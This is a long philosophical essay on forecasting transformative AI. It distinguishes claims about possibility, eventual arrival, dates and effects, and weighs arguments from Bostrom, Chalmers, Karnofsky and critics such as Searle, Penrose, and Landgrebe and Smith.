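# Whether a Long Future Justifies Confident Forecasts of Transformative AI

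## Possibility, date and outcome as separate claims

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether anyone will ever build it, when, and what would follow. A common argument is that it is rash to say transformative AI will never come, because humanity may have centuries or far longer ahead of it and AI has improved very quickly in recent years. People who reply to this often accept most of it, but point out that "it will come some day" is consistent with arrival in five years or nine hundred, and with prosperity, ruin or something less dramatic.

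Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different claims. At least four are in play:

- *Such AI is possible.* A machine could do everything a human scientist does, for instance, whether or not anybody ever makes one.
- *Someone will build it some day.* The neuroscientist Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, gives a popular version: we are going to build superhuman machines. He attaches no date.
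- *Someone will build it by a given year.* Writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, that is by 2036, at 10 per cent or more.
- *It will have a given effect.* Karnofsky also expected that AI able to do all the work of human scientists would dramatically speed up research.

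The first three claims are nested, because if people build transformative AI by 2036, they build it eventually, and if they ever build it, it was possible. So nobody can coherently give the dated claim a higher probability than the undated one, or the undated one a higher probability than bare possibility. But a high probability for the undated claim does not determine the probability of the dated one. A person can be 99 per cent sure that transformative AI will come eventually and have no idea whether its chance of arriving by 2036 is 2 per cent or 60. The fourth claim is conditional on someone building such a machine, so a person who thinks nobody ever will can still hold a view about what it would do.

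### What the terms cover

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky's essay, which defines it twice. The rough definition, given above, is AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought it would be a mistake to dismiss a third such transition as impossible, since two had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. The detailed definition lists things that would count. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if, at roughly the cost of hiring people, it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would count if it were itself the main driver of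 such a transition.

The rough definition requires society to change, but the jobs criterion in the detailed one requires only that a machine be able to do the work. That machine could in principle sit unused in a laboratory. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of cognitive work. That is a fair average of the definitions in circulation, which vary a good deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list eight, counting transformative AI as one of them. Some set the bar at a typical worker in most professions, others at the best human experts in virtually every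 cognitive task. (Language models drafted most of the text of that review, as its authors disclose; the authors directed, checked and revised it.)

An AI system could fit either term without fitting the other. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might transform society while lacking many human abilities. A system with every human ability might change little for a long time if it were very expensive or governments kept it out of most workplaces.

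People also disagree about how much change the word "transformative" requires. According to *Defining unpacking transformative AI*, some writers use it for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something as drastic as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy found that most people who read its definition underestimated the size of the change it had in mind, and published a short note to correct them. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Here, "transformative" refers to change on the larger scale.

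Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three stages, which removes much of the disagreement between forecasts. *Capability existence* is the first time a system with the ability exists anywhere, probably inside the company that made it. *Operational deployment* comes when people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation onset* comes when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

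The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. It is unclear whether AI will follow that pattern, because software spreads much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold.

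Forecasts can differ by decades depending on which stage they date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND review describes, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. The second question requires businesses to deploy the machines, which accounts for some of the 69-year gap. The review also attributes some of it to the wording of survey questions, which can shift answers by a decade or more even when the definition stays the same. The review defines "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier to achieve.

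Even the date of a transformation can be unclear. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen. It intended its AI forecasts in the same sense, so developments in the next few decades might lock in a transformation that takes much longer to play out. Someone in 2037 could live in a fairly ordinary world and still be unsure whether transformative AI had arrived by the forecast date.

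### Two ways of being confident

The word "confident" also has two senses. It can mean that a forecaster is nearly sure of a claim, for example, giving a 95 per cent probability that transformative AI will exist by the year 3000. It can also mean that a forecaster puts most of their probability on a narrow range of dates, such as 2031 to 2034. The first forecast may well be more likely to be right, but it is nearly useless to somebody planning a career or a law.

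In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a forecasting method *calibrated* if events to which it gives probability *p* happen with relative frequency *p*. A forecast is *sharp* to the extent that it concentrates its probability on a narrow range of outcomes.

Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. Ann forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning. Ben forecasts 90 per cent on 50 mornings, and it rains on 45 of those days. He forecasts 10 per cent on the other 150, and it rains on 15. Both are perfectly calibrated, since their percentages match how often it rained, but Ben's forecasts are sharper and much more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carl says rain is certain on 60 mornings and impossible on the rest. It rains on only 40 of the first group and on 20 of the second. His forecasts are the sharpest of the three, but they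 are badly calibrated.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, ran a more formal version as a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose centre moved from round to round. An ideal forecaster knew the centre. A "climatological" forecaster always issued the same wider curve, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which describes the long-run spread of all the numbers. A standard calibration check did not distinguish between them. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible *subject to* calibration. On this view, a vague forecast can honestly reflect what the forecaster knows, and its weakness is that someone with better information could do better.

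Widening the window from 20 years to 1,000 can only raise the probability that an event falls inside it, but it also makes the forecast less specific about when the event will happen. So the argument from a long future, if it works, makes people more confident that transformative AI will arrive at some point without helping them predict when.

Calibration is also hard to apply to AGI because AGI would arrive only once. Ann and Ben had 200 days, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to check forecasts against. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster's good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant, vague ones. Karnofsky dealt with this by saying how firmly he held his own probabilities. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10 per cent for transformative AI within 20 years, and highly confident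 that the estimate would be at least 1 per cent. This is confidence in the first sense, applied to a probability. It is compatible with his statement that he had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about timelines.

The "long horizon" in this debate is the span of future time, centuries or more, in which something could still happen. It is unrelated to the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's measure is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. "Task horizon" is a less confusing name for it.

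### Transformationalists and skeptics

The most direct attempt to map the disagreement is *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by Fisher and Severini, two scholars of government at Georgetown University. They argue that people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about history and technological change in general, and much less about AI itself. They sort these people into two camps, each with a strong and a weak form.

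"Transformationalists" hold that continued AI development will profoundly affect society. Strong transformationalists regard this as inevitable, while weak ones think it likely. Fisher and Severini's main examples of the strong view are Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted in 1983 a technological "singularity" after which human affairs would become unrecognizable. Kurzweil, an inventor, dates the singularity to the mid-2040s and derives it from a law of accelerating returns that he traces back to the Big Bang. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds the weak view. In 2009 he argued that the outcome depends on whether current trends in technology continue and whether superintelligence is technically feasible. He thought both conditions were probable but not guaranteed.

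"Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to this. Weak skeptics accept long-run technology forecasting but dispute the transformationalists' models. Theodore Modis, for example, argues that the growth Kurzweil calls exponential is the steep middle of an S-curve and will flatten. Some strong skeptics, such as the philosophers of mind Searle and McGinn, doubt that anyone could construct a non-biological intelligence. Others, such as the philosopher of AI Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, distrust long-range prediction itself. Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

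Fisher and Severini then name three questions that any position has to answer, openly or by assumption:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we tell if we had achieved it?
2. Over what time frame is it appropriate to make predictions about technology?
3. Will technology grow exponentially, keep a steady pace, or stagnate?

They frame the third as a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that slow them. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, we get the world Kurzweil predicts. If the two keep pace with each other, progress is steady. If bottlenecks outpace innovations, each new idea takes more time and effort than the last.

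Fisher and Severini's main conclusion from these questions is that the transformationalist carries a heavy burden of argument. To justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon, the transformationalist has to show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The strongest transformationalist has to be *certain* of all this, which Fisher and Severini think is closer to faith than to science. They allow that the weaker form is easier to defend. They also worry that belief in inevitability may help bring AGI about by setting off a race.

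This seems right as a criticism of Kurzweil. A date in the 2040s depends on several uncertain premises all being true, so it cannot be certain. But Fisher and Severini are less convincing when they say that the answers to their questions are not open to scientific proof, because some of the evidence they report is ordinary data. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which bears on the third question. They also report that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off around 72 per cent. American use is now about 92 per cent and still rising, which contradicts his forecast about the shape of technological growth.

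The larger problem is that the two camps bundle the four claims together. Fisher and Severini use "on the horizon" and "inevitable" in similar ways, though the first is a claim about dates and the second need not be. Exponential growth matters a great deal to someone who expects AGI by 2045. Someone who claims only that AGI will come eventually needs just steady progress, and even slow and increasingly expensive progress might be enough if it doesn't stop short. The eventual claim still needs support, but not the kind Fisher and Severini describe. It requires that non-biological intelligence be possible and that people keep working on it without a disaster or ban ending the effort. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a claim of roughly this kind.

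The strong skeptics also make different kinds of claims. Searle's position, as Fisher and Severini present it, implies that nobody will ever build a genuinely intelligent machine, which is a prediction about the whole future. Boden's position is that nobody can make meaningful predictions that far ahead. If she is right, "never" is as unsupported as "by 2045". Karl Popper's argument that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge also counts against both predictions. Acemoglu's doubts concern effects on the economy, so he could in principle grant that AGI is possible, even near, and still expect little change in the ten years he forecasts. Sarma and colleagues treat skepticism about economic effects as a separate dimension for this reason.

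Several people don't fit neatly into these categories. Vinge, one of the first strong transformationalists, was more confident in 1983 that the singularity would come than he was about the technical process that would produce it, which he said nobody could yet predict. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quotes, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know. He was therefore skeptical about dates but left open whether it would eventually happen. Karnofsky refused to call a transformation impossible and denied that anyone had grounds for confidence about its timing, but he still gave a probability for 2036.

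## The case that, given enough time, "never" is a weak prediction

Anyone who says that transformative AI will never come is making a prediction about every year from now until people stop inventing things. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) considers similar predictions about much longer lives, drugs that improve thinking and other changes to human nature. He asks whether the doubters think these things are not feasible at all, or only that they won't come soon. He grants that some of the technologies will be difficult to develop, but he doesn't think this is much reason to believe that nobody will have them in two hundred years, or in ten thousand.

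Someone who says transformative AI will never arrive may, on reflection, mean "not in my lifetime", which is far easier to defend. The argument from a long future is a problem only for people who literally mean "never".

### Ruling out every design

To show that nobody will ever build a certain kind of machine, you have to show that every possible design would fail, including those nobody has thought of yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, credit this point to essays by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Both essays look at why clever experts have so often called a coming invention impossible, which Clarke attributed to failures of nerve and imagination.

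Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technological development to crossing a foggy forest full of connecting paths, some of which end at an immovable boulder. An expert who has walked these paths for decades may have met a boulder on every one they tried, but that doesn't show there is no way through, because a single open path is enough. For example, even a correct argument that language models will never do the work of human scientists would rule out only one path to transformative AI.

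Sometimes a general principle rules out every design at once. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, for example, so nobody needs to inspect their blueprints. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make an exception for arguments from the laws of physics, and a good case that AI will never match people would have to be something like one of those arguments.

However, something can be hard to rule out and still be unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that experts have also wrongly predicted advances, such as flying cars and moon bases, perhaps because they did not foresee all the obstacles. They try to account for both kinds of error in their own forecast. They put the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 at 0.4 per cent, but consider it "rather likely" by 2100.

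### Bostrom's conjecture

In a longer essay with the same title and year, *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom generalizes this idea into the *technological completion conjecture*. He conjectures that as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" means consistent with the laws of physics and material constraints.

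The words "important basic capabilities" narrow the conjecture a good deal. A capability is something people can do, whatever technology they use to do it. People could have crossed the Atlantic by air in airships, seaplanes or jets, so the conjecture doesn't imply that anyone will build every possible aircraft. "Important" and "basic" presumably also exclude feats that nobody would bother with. Human-level AI seems well within the conjecture's scope, since Bostrom lists whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence among the fundamental questions about humanity's future.

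The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* notes that Bostrom also proposed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it leaves out the qualifier and paraphrases the conjecture as covering all the technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That claim is much stronger, and the toast robot might well be a counterexample.

Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability without using it. So if the conjecture is true, we would get machines that *could* do most jobs, but not necessarily the upheaval in Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI.

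Bostrom illustrates the conjecture with sand poured into a large but finite box. The sand is research effort, and the box's volume represents all the basic capabilities that possible technologies could provide. Where you pour determines which piles rise first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. The reasoning is that nobody has to aim at a neglected capability for it to arrive. Either people reach it by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The history of neural networks fits this fairly well, since researchers trained many of them on graphics chips originally designed for video games.

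The analogy works only if sand can reach every corner of the box. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never manage to develop it, even with unlimited time. Or people might never develop a technology that is within their reach, even though other research continues. He also accepts that someone could believe the conjecture and still expect research to stop before the box is full. He suggests that readers who find the conjecture plausible but not strictly true should look for the exceptions.

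Bostrom also argues that the longer the period we consider, the less plausible it is that technology will stay near its present level. If civilization keeps collapsing and recovering, and every cycle carries some chance of breaking through to a much higher level or of ending in extinction, then one or the other will eventually happen unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. A permanent plateau is more credible than endless cycling, because a very stable political system with powerful surveillance might deliberately keep things as they are. A longer future gives advanced technology more time to arrive, but it also raises the cumulative probability of extinction, which would prevent it. Bostrom notes that the yearly risk might fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

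### Chalmers's argument

The conjecture is about technology in general, so it gives no particular reason to think that human-level AI is possible in the first place. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers two. His main subject is an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. He defines three levels:

- *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
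- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He then argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", and the argument depends heavily on that condition.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Many advocates of the singularity had expected human-level AI within decades. Chalmers thought that allowing centuries made the prediction "conservative rather than radical", while keeping it close enough to the present to be interesting. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one half. So most of the probability he gave to this century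 fell after about 2040.

*The emulation argument* is his main support for the first step. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine, by simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

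Chalmers argues from three premises that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. The first is that the brain is a machine, which biology supports, since every other organ seems to be one. The second is that we will be able to emulate the brain before long. He bases this on the claim that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and on steady progress in understanding and simulating living things. The third, that such an emulation would be AI, is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that behaves like a superintelligent being will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. Lucas, Penrose, Dreyfus and Searle each reject some part of this argument.

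The centuries matter most for the second premise, as Chalmers says in his reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*. In response to the objection that the brain may be too complex to emulate, he guesses that by 2100 people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allows another century for whatever structure remains and a third century for the body and its surroundings, but admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" are not science.

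The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped how they connect. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the leaders of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, expected to succeed by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. In 2023, after a decade of work, the simulated worms still could not crawl or eat. This delay is evidence against human brain emulation by 2040, but much weaker evidence against it by 2300.

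Chalmers thought machine learning or artificial evolution might produce AI before emulation does. The emulation argument requires only that one route work, so emulation doesn't have to come first.

*The evolutionary argument* is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers later demoted this argument to a secondary role, partly because of an objection by the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If intelligent life were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one planet in a trillion trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. So we can infer less from our existence than it seems about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Chalmers agrees that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is better evidence, but doesn't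 think it settles the matter.

The later steps, from AI to AI+ and AI++, depend on a further assumption. Chalmers assumes that machines with greater intelligence will be proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But he recognises that returns might diminish, with a gain of 10 per cent leading to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. In that case the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however much time is allowed. The claim that transformative AI will eventually arrive doesn't depend on these steps, because AI that merely matched human scientists at a reasonable cost would be enough.

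### Defeaters and the meaning of "intelligence"

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into *situational* ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and *motivational* ones, such as a lack of interest or a ban. He considers the motivational kind more likely.

Chalmers's argument makes a real claim about what people have the capacity to do, even with the qualifier "absent defeaters." He anticipated the objection that the qualifier makes the argument empty, since anything will happen unless something stops it, and he defined defeaters narrowly. If the brain turned out not to be a machine, or if nobody could ever emulate it, those facts would make a premise false rather than count as defeaters.

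The boundary between a defeater and a lack of capacity is not perfectly sharp. Suppose emulating a brain would take more energy than humanity could ever collect. Chalmers says that we could describe this limit as a defeater, or say that we never had the capacity. He thinks the choice matters little for his purposes. For someone who wants to know whether AI will actually arrive, the limit matters under either description, because it would prevent AI from arriving.

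Another objection is that nobody has said clearly what intelligence is, so talk of AI+ and AI++ means very little. Chalmers's three definitions assume that we can compare the intelligence of any two systems, but he also restates the argument without using the word "intelligence". This version requires some capacity, such as programming ability, that we can build into machines to a greater degree than we have it ourselves, and that improves a machine's ability to create machines with more of it. Increasing this capacity must also increase others that we care about, such as the ability to do science.

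Chalmers uses the same strategy against critics in his reply. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield worried that human intelligence involves understanding as well as information processing. Chalmers answers that we can equate intelligence with understanding if we like, and the arguments will still hold. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence we devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

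I think these answers succeed against the charge of meaninglessness. — 

Each substitute for "intelligence" needs its own evidence, though. Chalmers accepts that it is an open question which abilities rise together, and that calculation may well improve faster than wisdom. This is less of a problem for transformative AI, because Karnofsky defines it by the work a machine can do, without mentioning intelligence.

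### Two versions with less machinery

The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's argument was more elaborate than it needed to be. He argued that mental capacity has been growing throughout history, and that extrapolating this growth leads to superintelligence. According to Chalmers, Hanson pointed to cultural development and to the Flynn effect, the tendency of IQ scores to rise by about three points per decade. If these trends will lead to superintelligence anyway, Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to be interesting.

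Chalmers replies that Hanson has ignored the time limit. Three points per decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive, but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. Culture may have produced a gap of that size, but it took about 100,000 years. Chalmers says that Hanson gives no argument for such an enormous speed-up. That seems a little harsh, because history offers some support for one. Bostrom, citing earlier work by Hanson, notes that the doubling time of the world economy fell drastically with the agricultural transition and again with the industrial revolution. Two examples are limited evidence for a general law, but another such change this century could leave the economy orders of magnitude larger by 2100.

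In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson argues that "soon" has little meaning until we compare it with some other timescale. If a doctor says cancer will kill you soon, you want to know whether that means before somebody finds a cure, or before your children grow up. Similarly, 300 years might contain as much change as the last 100,000, in which case "within centuries" would be a long way off for the people living through them.

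Hanson's version has the advantage of needing no premises about brains, but it supports a less specific conclusion. A civilization could become vastly more capable because educated people had better tools and institutions, without ever building a machine that did a scientist's work unaided. The extrapolation also assumes that growth will continue, which someone who says "never" might deny.

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky says he thinks that humanity, or its digital descendants, may eventually settle the galaxy, and that advanced AI could start the necessary explosion in productivity this century. He then imagines a reader who agrees that the galaxy will be settled but expects it to take 500 years. Even if civilizations keep collapsing and it takes 100,000 years, about ten times as long as civilization has existed, the difference from his own view is less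 than a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history. He concludes that, either way, we live in the tiny sliver of time just before a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up.

This argument is about how unusual our era is, and it gives no reason to expect AI in one century over another. A difference in timing too small to see on a chart of billions of years can still be longer than recorded history. Karnofsky acknowledges that the slow view is less urgent for people alive now.

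Karnofsky lists many reasons why humanity might never settle the galaxy, including that space settlement may be effectively impossible, that people may not want it, and that humanity may destroy itself first. He gives these and the other possibilities on his list a combined probability of more than 50 per cent. But he finds it hard to accept that there is *no way* it will happen, because that claim would require extraordinary confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of distant generations or the certainty of extinction.

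### What more time can and cannot supply

Extra time helps some parts of the argument much more than others. It gives people longer to try new designs, make computers cheaper and learn how brains work. It also makes temporary obstacles matter less. A depression, a war or fifty years of public hostility to AI could make a forecast for 2050 wrong without affecting one for the year 3000.

More time cannot change whether the brain is a machine, or whether people are capable of building a machine with human abilities. Suppose someone thinks it 90 per cent likely that people are capable of building one. If they are, this person sees an 80 per cent chance that they will keep working for as long as it takes, with no disaster or ban permanently ending the effort. The probability that such a machine will eventually arrive is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Waiting a million years instead of a thousand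 cannot raise this figure, because the 80 per cent already allows for as much time as necessary. That leaves a 28 per cent probability of "never", which is not negligible.

The case for a high first number is fairly good. The human brain shows that the laws of physics permit human-level intelligence in a small object with modest energy needs, so if the brain is a machine, a machine with such intelligence is physically possible. People may still be unable to build one, because evolution might have produced an arrangement that no engineer could reproduce. But given Chalmers's argument, anyone who says so should explain what the obstacle is and why it would remain after several centuries of neuroscience.

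The second number is harder to estimate, and the long future doesn't clearly raise it. Chalmers thought a ban on AI was entirely possible but was not convinced that one could last indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then develop AI first. Competition of this kind makes a permanent ban difficult. Bostrom observes that in the past, when one country stopped growing, others kept growing and eventually gained the power to invade it or force it to reform. But he also describes a possible world order with a single decision-maker, no outside rivals and enough surveillance to prevent a revolt. Such a government could perhaps maintain a ban for as long as it lasted.

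## The case that human-level machines may never be built

Someone can believe that nobody will ever build a human-level machine for at least three different reasons, and a longer future affects each of them differently:

- *Such a machine is impossible in principle.* Something about minds puts them beyond any machine.
- *It is possible, but nobody could find it.* A suitable program exists among all possible programs, but searching for it would take more computation than anyone could ever have.
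- *People could build it, but never do.* Research gets too expensive, civilization collapses for good, or people decide not to build it and stick to that decision.

### Gödel's theorem

One of the oldest arguments for impossibility comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas. In 1961 he appealed to a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving things. In a passage that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes and then disputes, Lucas explains that any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains a formula meaning, in effect, "This formula is unprovable-in-the-system". If the system proved the formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula, which makes the formula true. Lucas thought that every machine is a formal system in physical form. If so, for any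 machine there is a truth that we can see but the machine cannot prove.

The physicist Roger Penrose later added another version. Let F be a formal system containing every method of proof open to human beings. A mathematician who trusts her own methods and believes that F describes them can apply Gödel's construction to F combined with that belief. She then sees the truth of a statement that the combined system cannot prove, even though that system is supposed to contain all her methods of proof. Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

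Both versions require the mathematician to know more than she plausibly does. From Gödel's theorem, she can conclude that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, but a machine can prove this too. To conclude that the formula is true, she has to know that the system is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

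Chalmers also thinks these arguments fail, but his case for AI does not depend on their failure, because an AI need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose himself regards the brain as a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a machine limited to ordinary computation could never create one that goes beyond it. Chalmers replied that the machine may not need to. If human thought is ordinary computation, then mice, apes and Einstein all fall within the same limits, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near the top of what those limits allow. If human thought is something more, then nature contains processes that go beyond ordinary computation, and an AI able to manipulate the physical world might build a machine that uses them.

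Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would do little to rule out transformative AI, because a machine that could not prove one particular truth about itself could still develop vaccines.

### Dreyfus, Searle and the immaterial mind

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that no computer could emulate human thinking, because the brain does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Much of the AI research of his day consisted of writing such rules. Chalmers replies that even if Dreyfus is right about the brain, it may still be a mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, and people could build an artificial one. Language models are networks of roughly this sort, and nobody programs the rules of grammar into them. They also run on ordinary chips, so a computer can follow strict rules in its circuits without applying strict rules to its subject.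 Dreyfus may well have been right about the programs he criticised, but his argument does not rule out other kinds of machine.

Other critics think that intelligence requires a body, as Francis Heylighen suggested in response to Chalmers, or a culture, as Chris Nunn suggested. Chalmers answers that engineers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the environment along with the brain. Simulating both would take more resources than simulating a brain alone, but that is no reason to think human-level machines will never be built.

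John Searle objected in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the results. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a book of rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. People outside pass in questions and get back excellent answers, yet the man has no idea what the questions or answers mean.

Searle could be right that the room understands nothing without this making any difference to whether transformative AI arrives, which is why Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. If the room produced a cure for malaria, the cure would work whether or not the room understood it. Searle's argument matters a great deal to the question of whether a machine could be conscious, but it gives no reason to expect that machines can't do human jobs.

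Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that the brain is not a mechanical system. If the mind is partly non-physical, and the non-physical part affects what the brain does, it might be impossible to copy the process that produces human behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for the stronger view that a non-physical part of the mind affects the brain. He also doubts that a causal role for consciousness would be impossible to emulate, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. If the stronger view were true, and no other kind of process could produce equivalent behaviour, more time would not lead to human-level machines.

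### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say that the mind is entirely physical, but they still think that AGI is impossible:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. To reproduce human intelligence on a computer, you need an adequate model of whatever generates it.
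2. A human being in a natural and social environment generates it, and this is a *complex system*. It evolves, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

Faster computers make no difference to this argument, because the missing ingredient is the model.

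The more formal part of the case concerns *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one example for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble that is not ergodic, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Suppose four people start with £100 each, play two rounds, and each get a different one of the four possible sequences of results. They finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average wealth has grown by 5 per cent a round, to £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. Someone who keeps playing loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run and almost certainly ends up with next to nothing.

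A machine learning system learns from past examples, and the usual theory guarantees good performance on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its environment never satisfy this condition. A conversation, for instance, creates new contexts and changes the intentions of the people in it. If they are right, even excellent results in training don't guarantee that a system will handle human behaviour well in the future.

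But people have no guarantee of handling new situations well either. Doctors who treated Covid-19 in early 2020 had trained on other diseases, and although they made mistakes, their training was still very useful. A human-level machine would have to handle new situations about as well as people do, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that it couldn't.

Landgrebe and Smith also consider two replies based on mathematics and physics. The first relies on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, as closely as you like. They answer, correctly, that these theorems assume a fixed function to approximate and do not guarantee that training will find the right network.

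The other reply is that the brain is a physical system, and a sufficiently powerful computer can simulate any finite physical system. This is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which Landgrebe and Smith call an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, and that nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain, let alone its surroundings. Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through life and would not predict an open environment.

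That last point is too large a concession. Each of us has only one path through life. A simulated chemist who had the sort of ideas real chemists have would be a human-level AI, even if she could not predict next year's share prices.

The point about measurement is stronger, but Chalmers requires only a simulation that reproduces approximate patterns of behaviour, which might leave out most of what the particles do. Landgrebe and Smith think the whole system has to work, because drugs and psychiatric illnesses that disturb part of it can badly impair thinking. This shows that some details matter, but people can still think as they age, after minor injuries and after drinking coffee, so many other details evidently don't matter.

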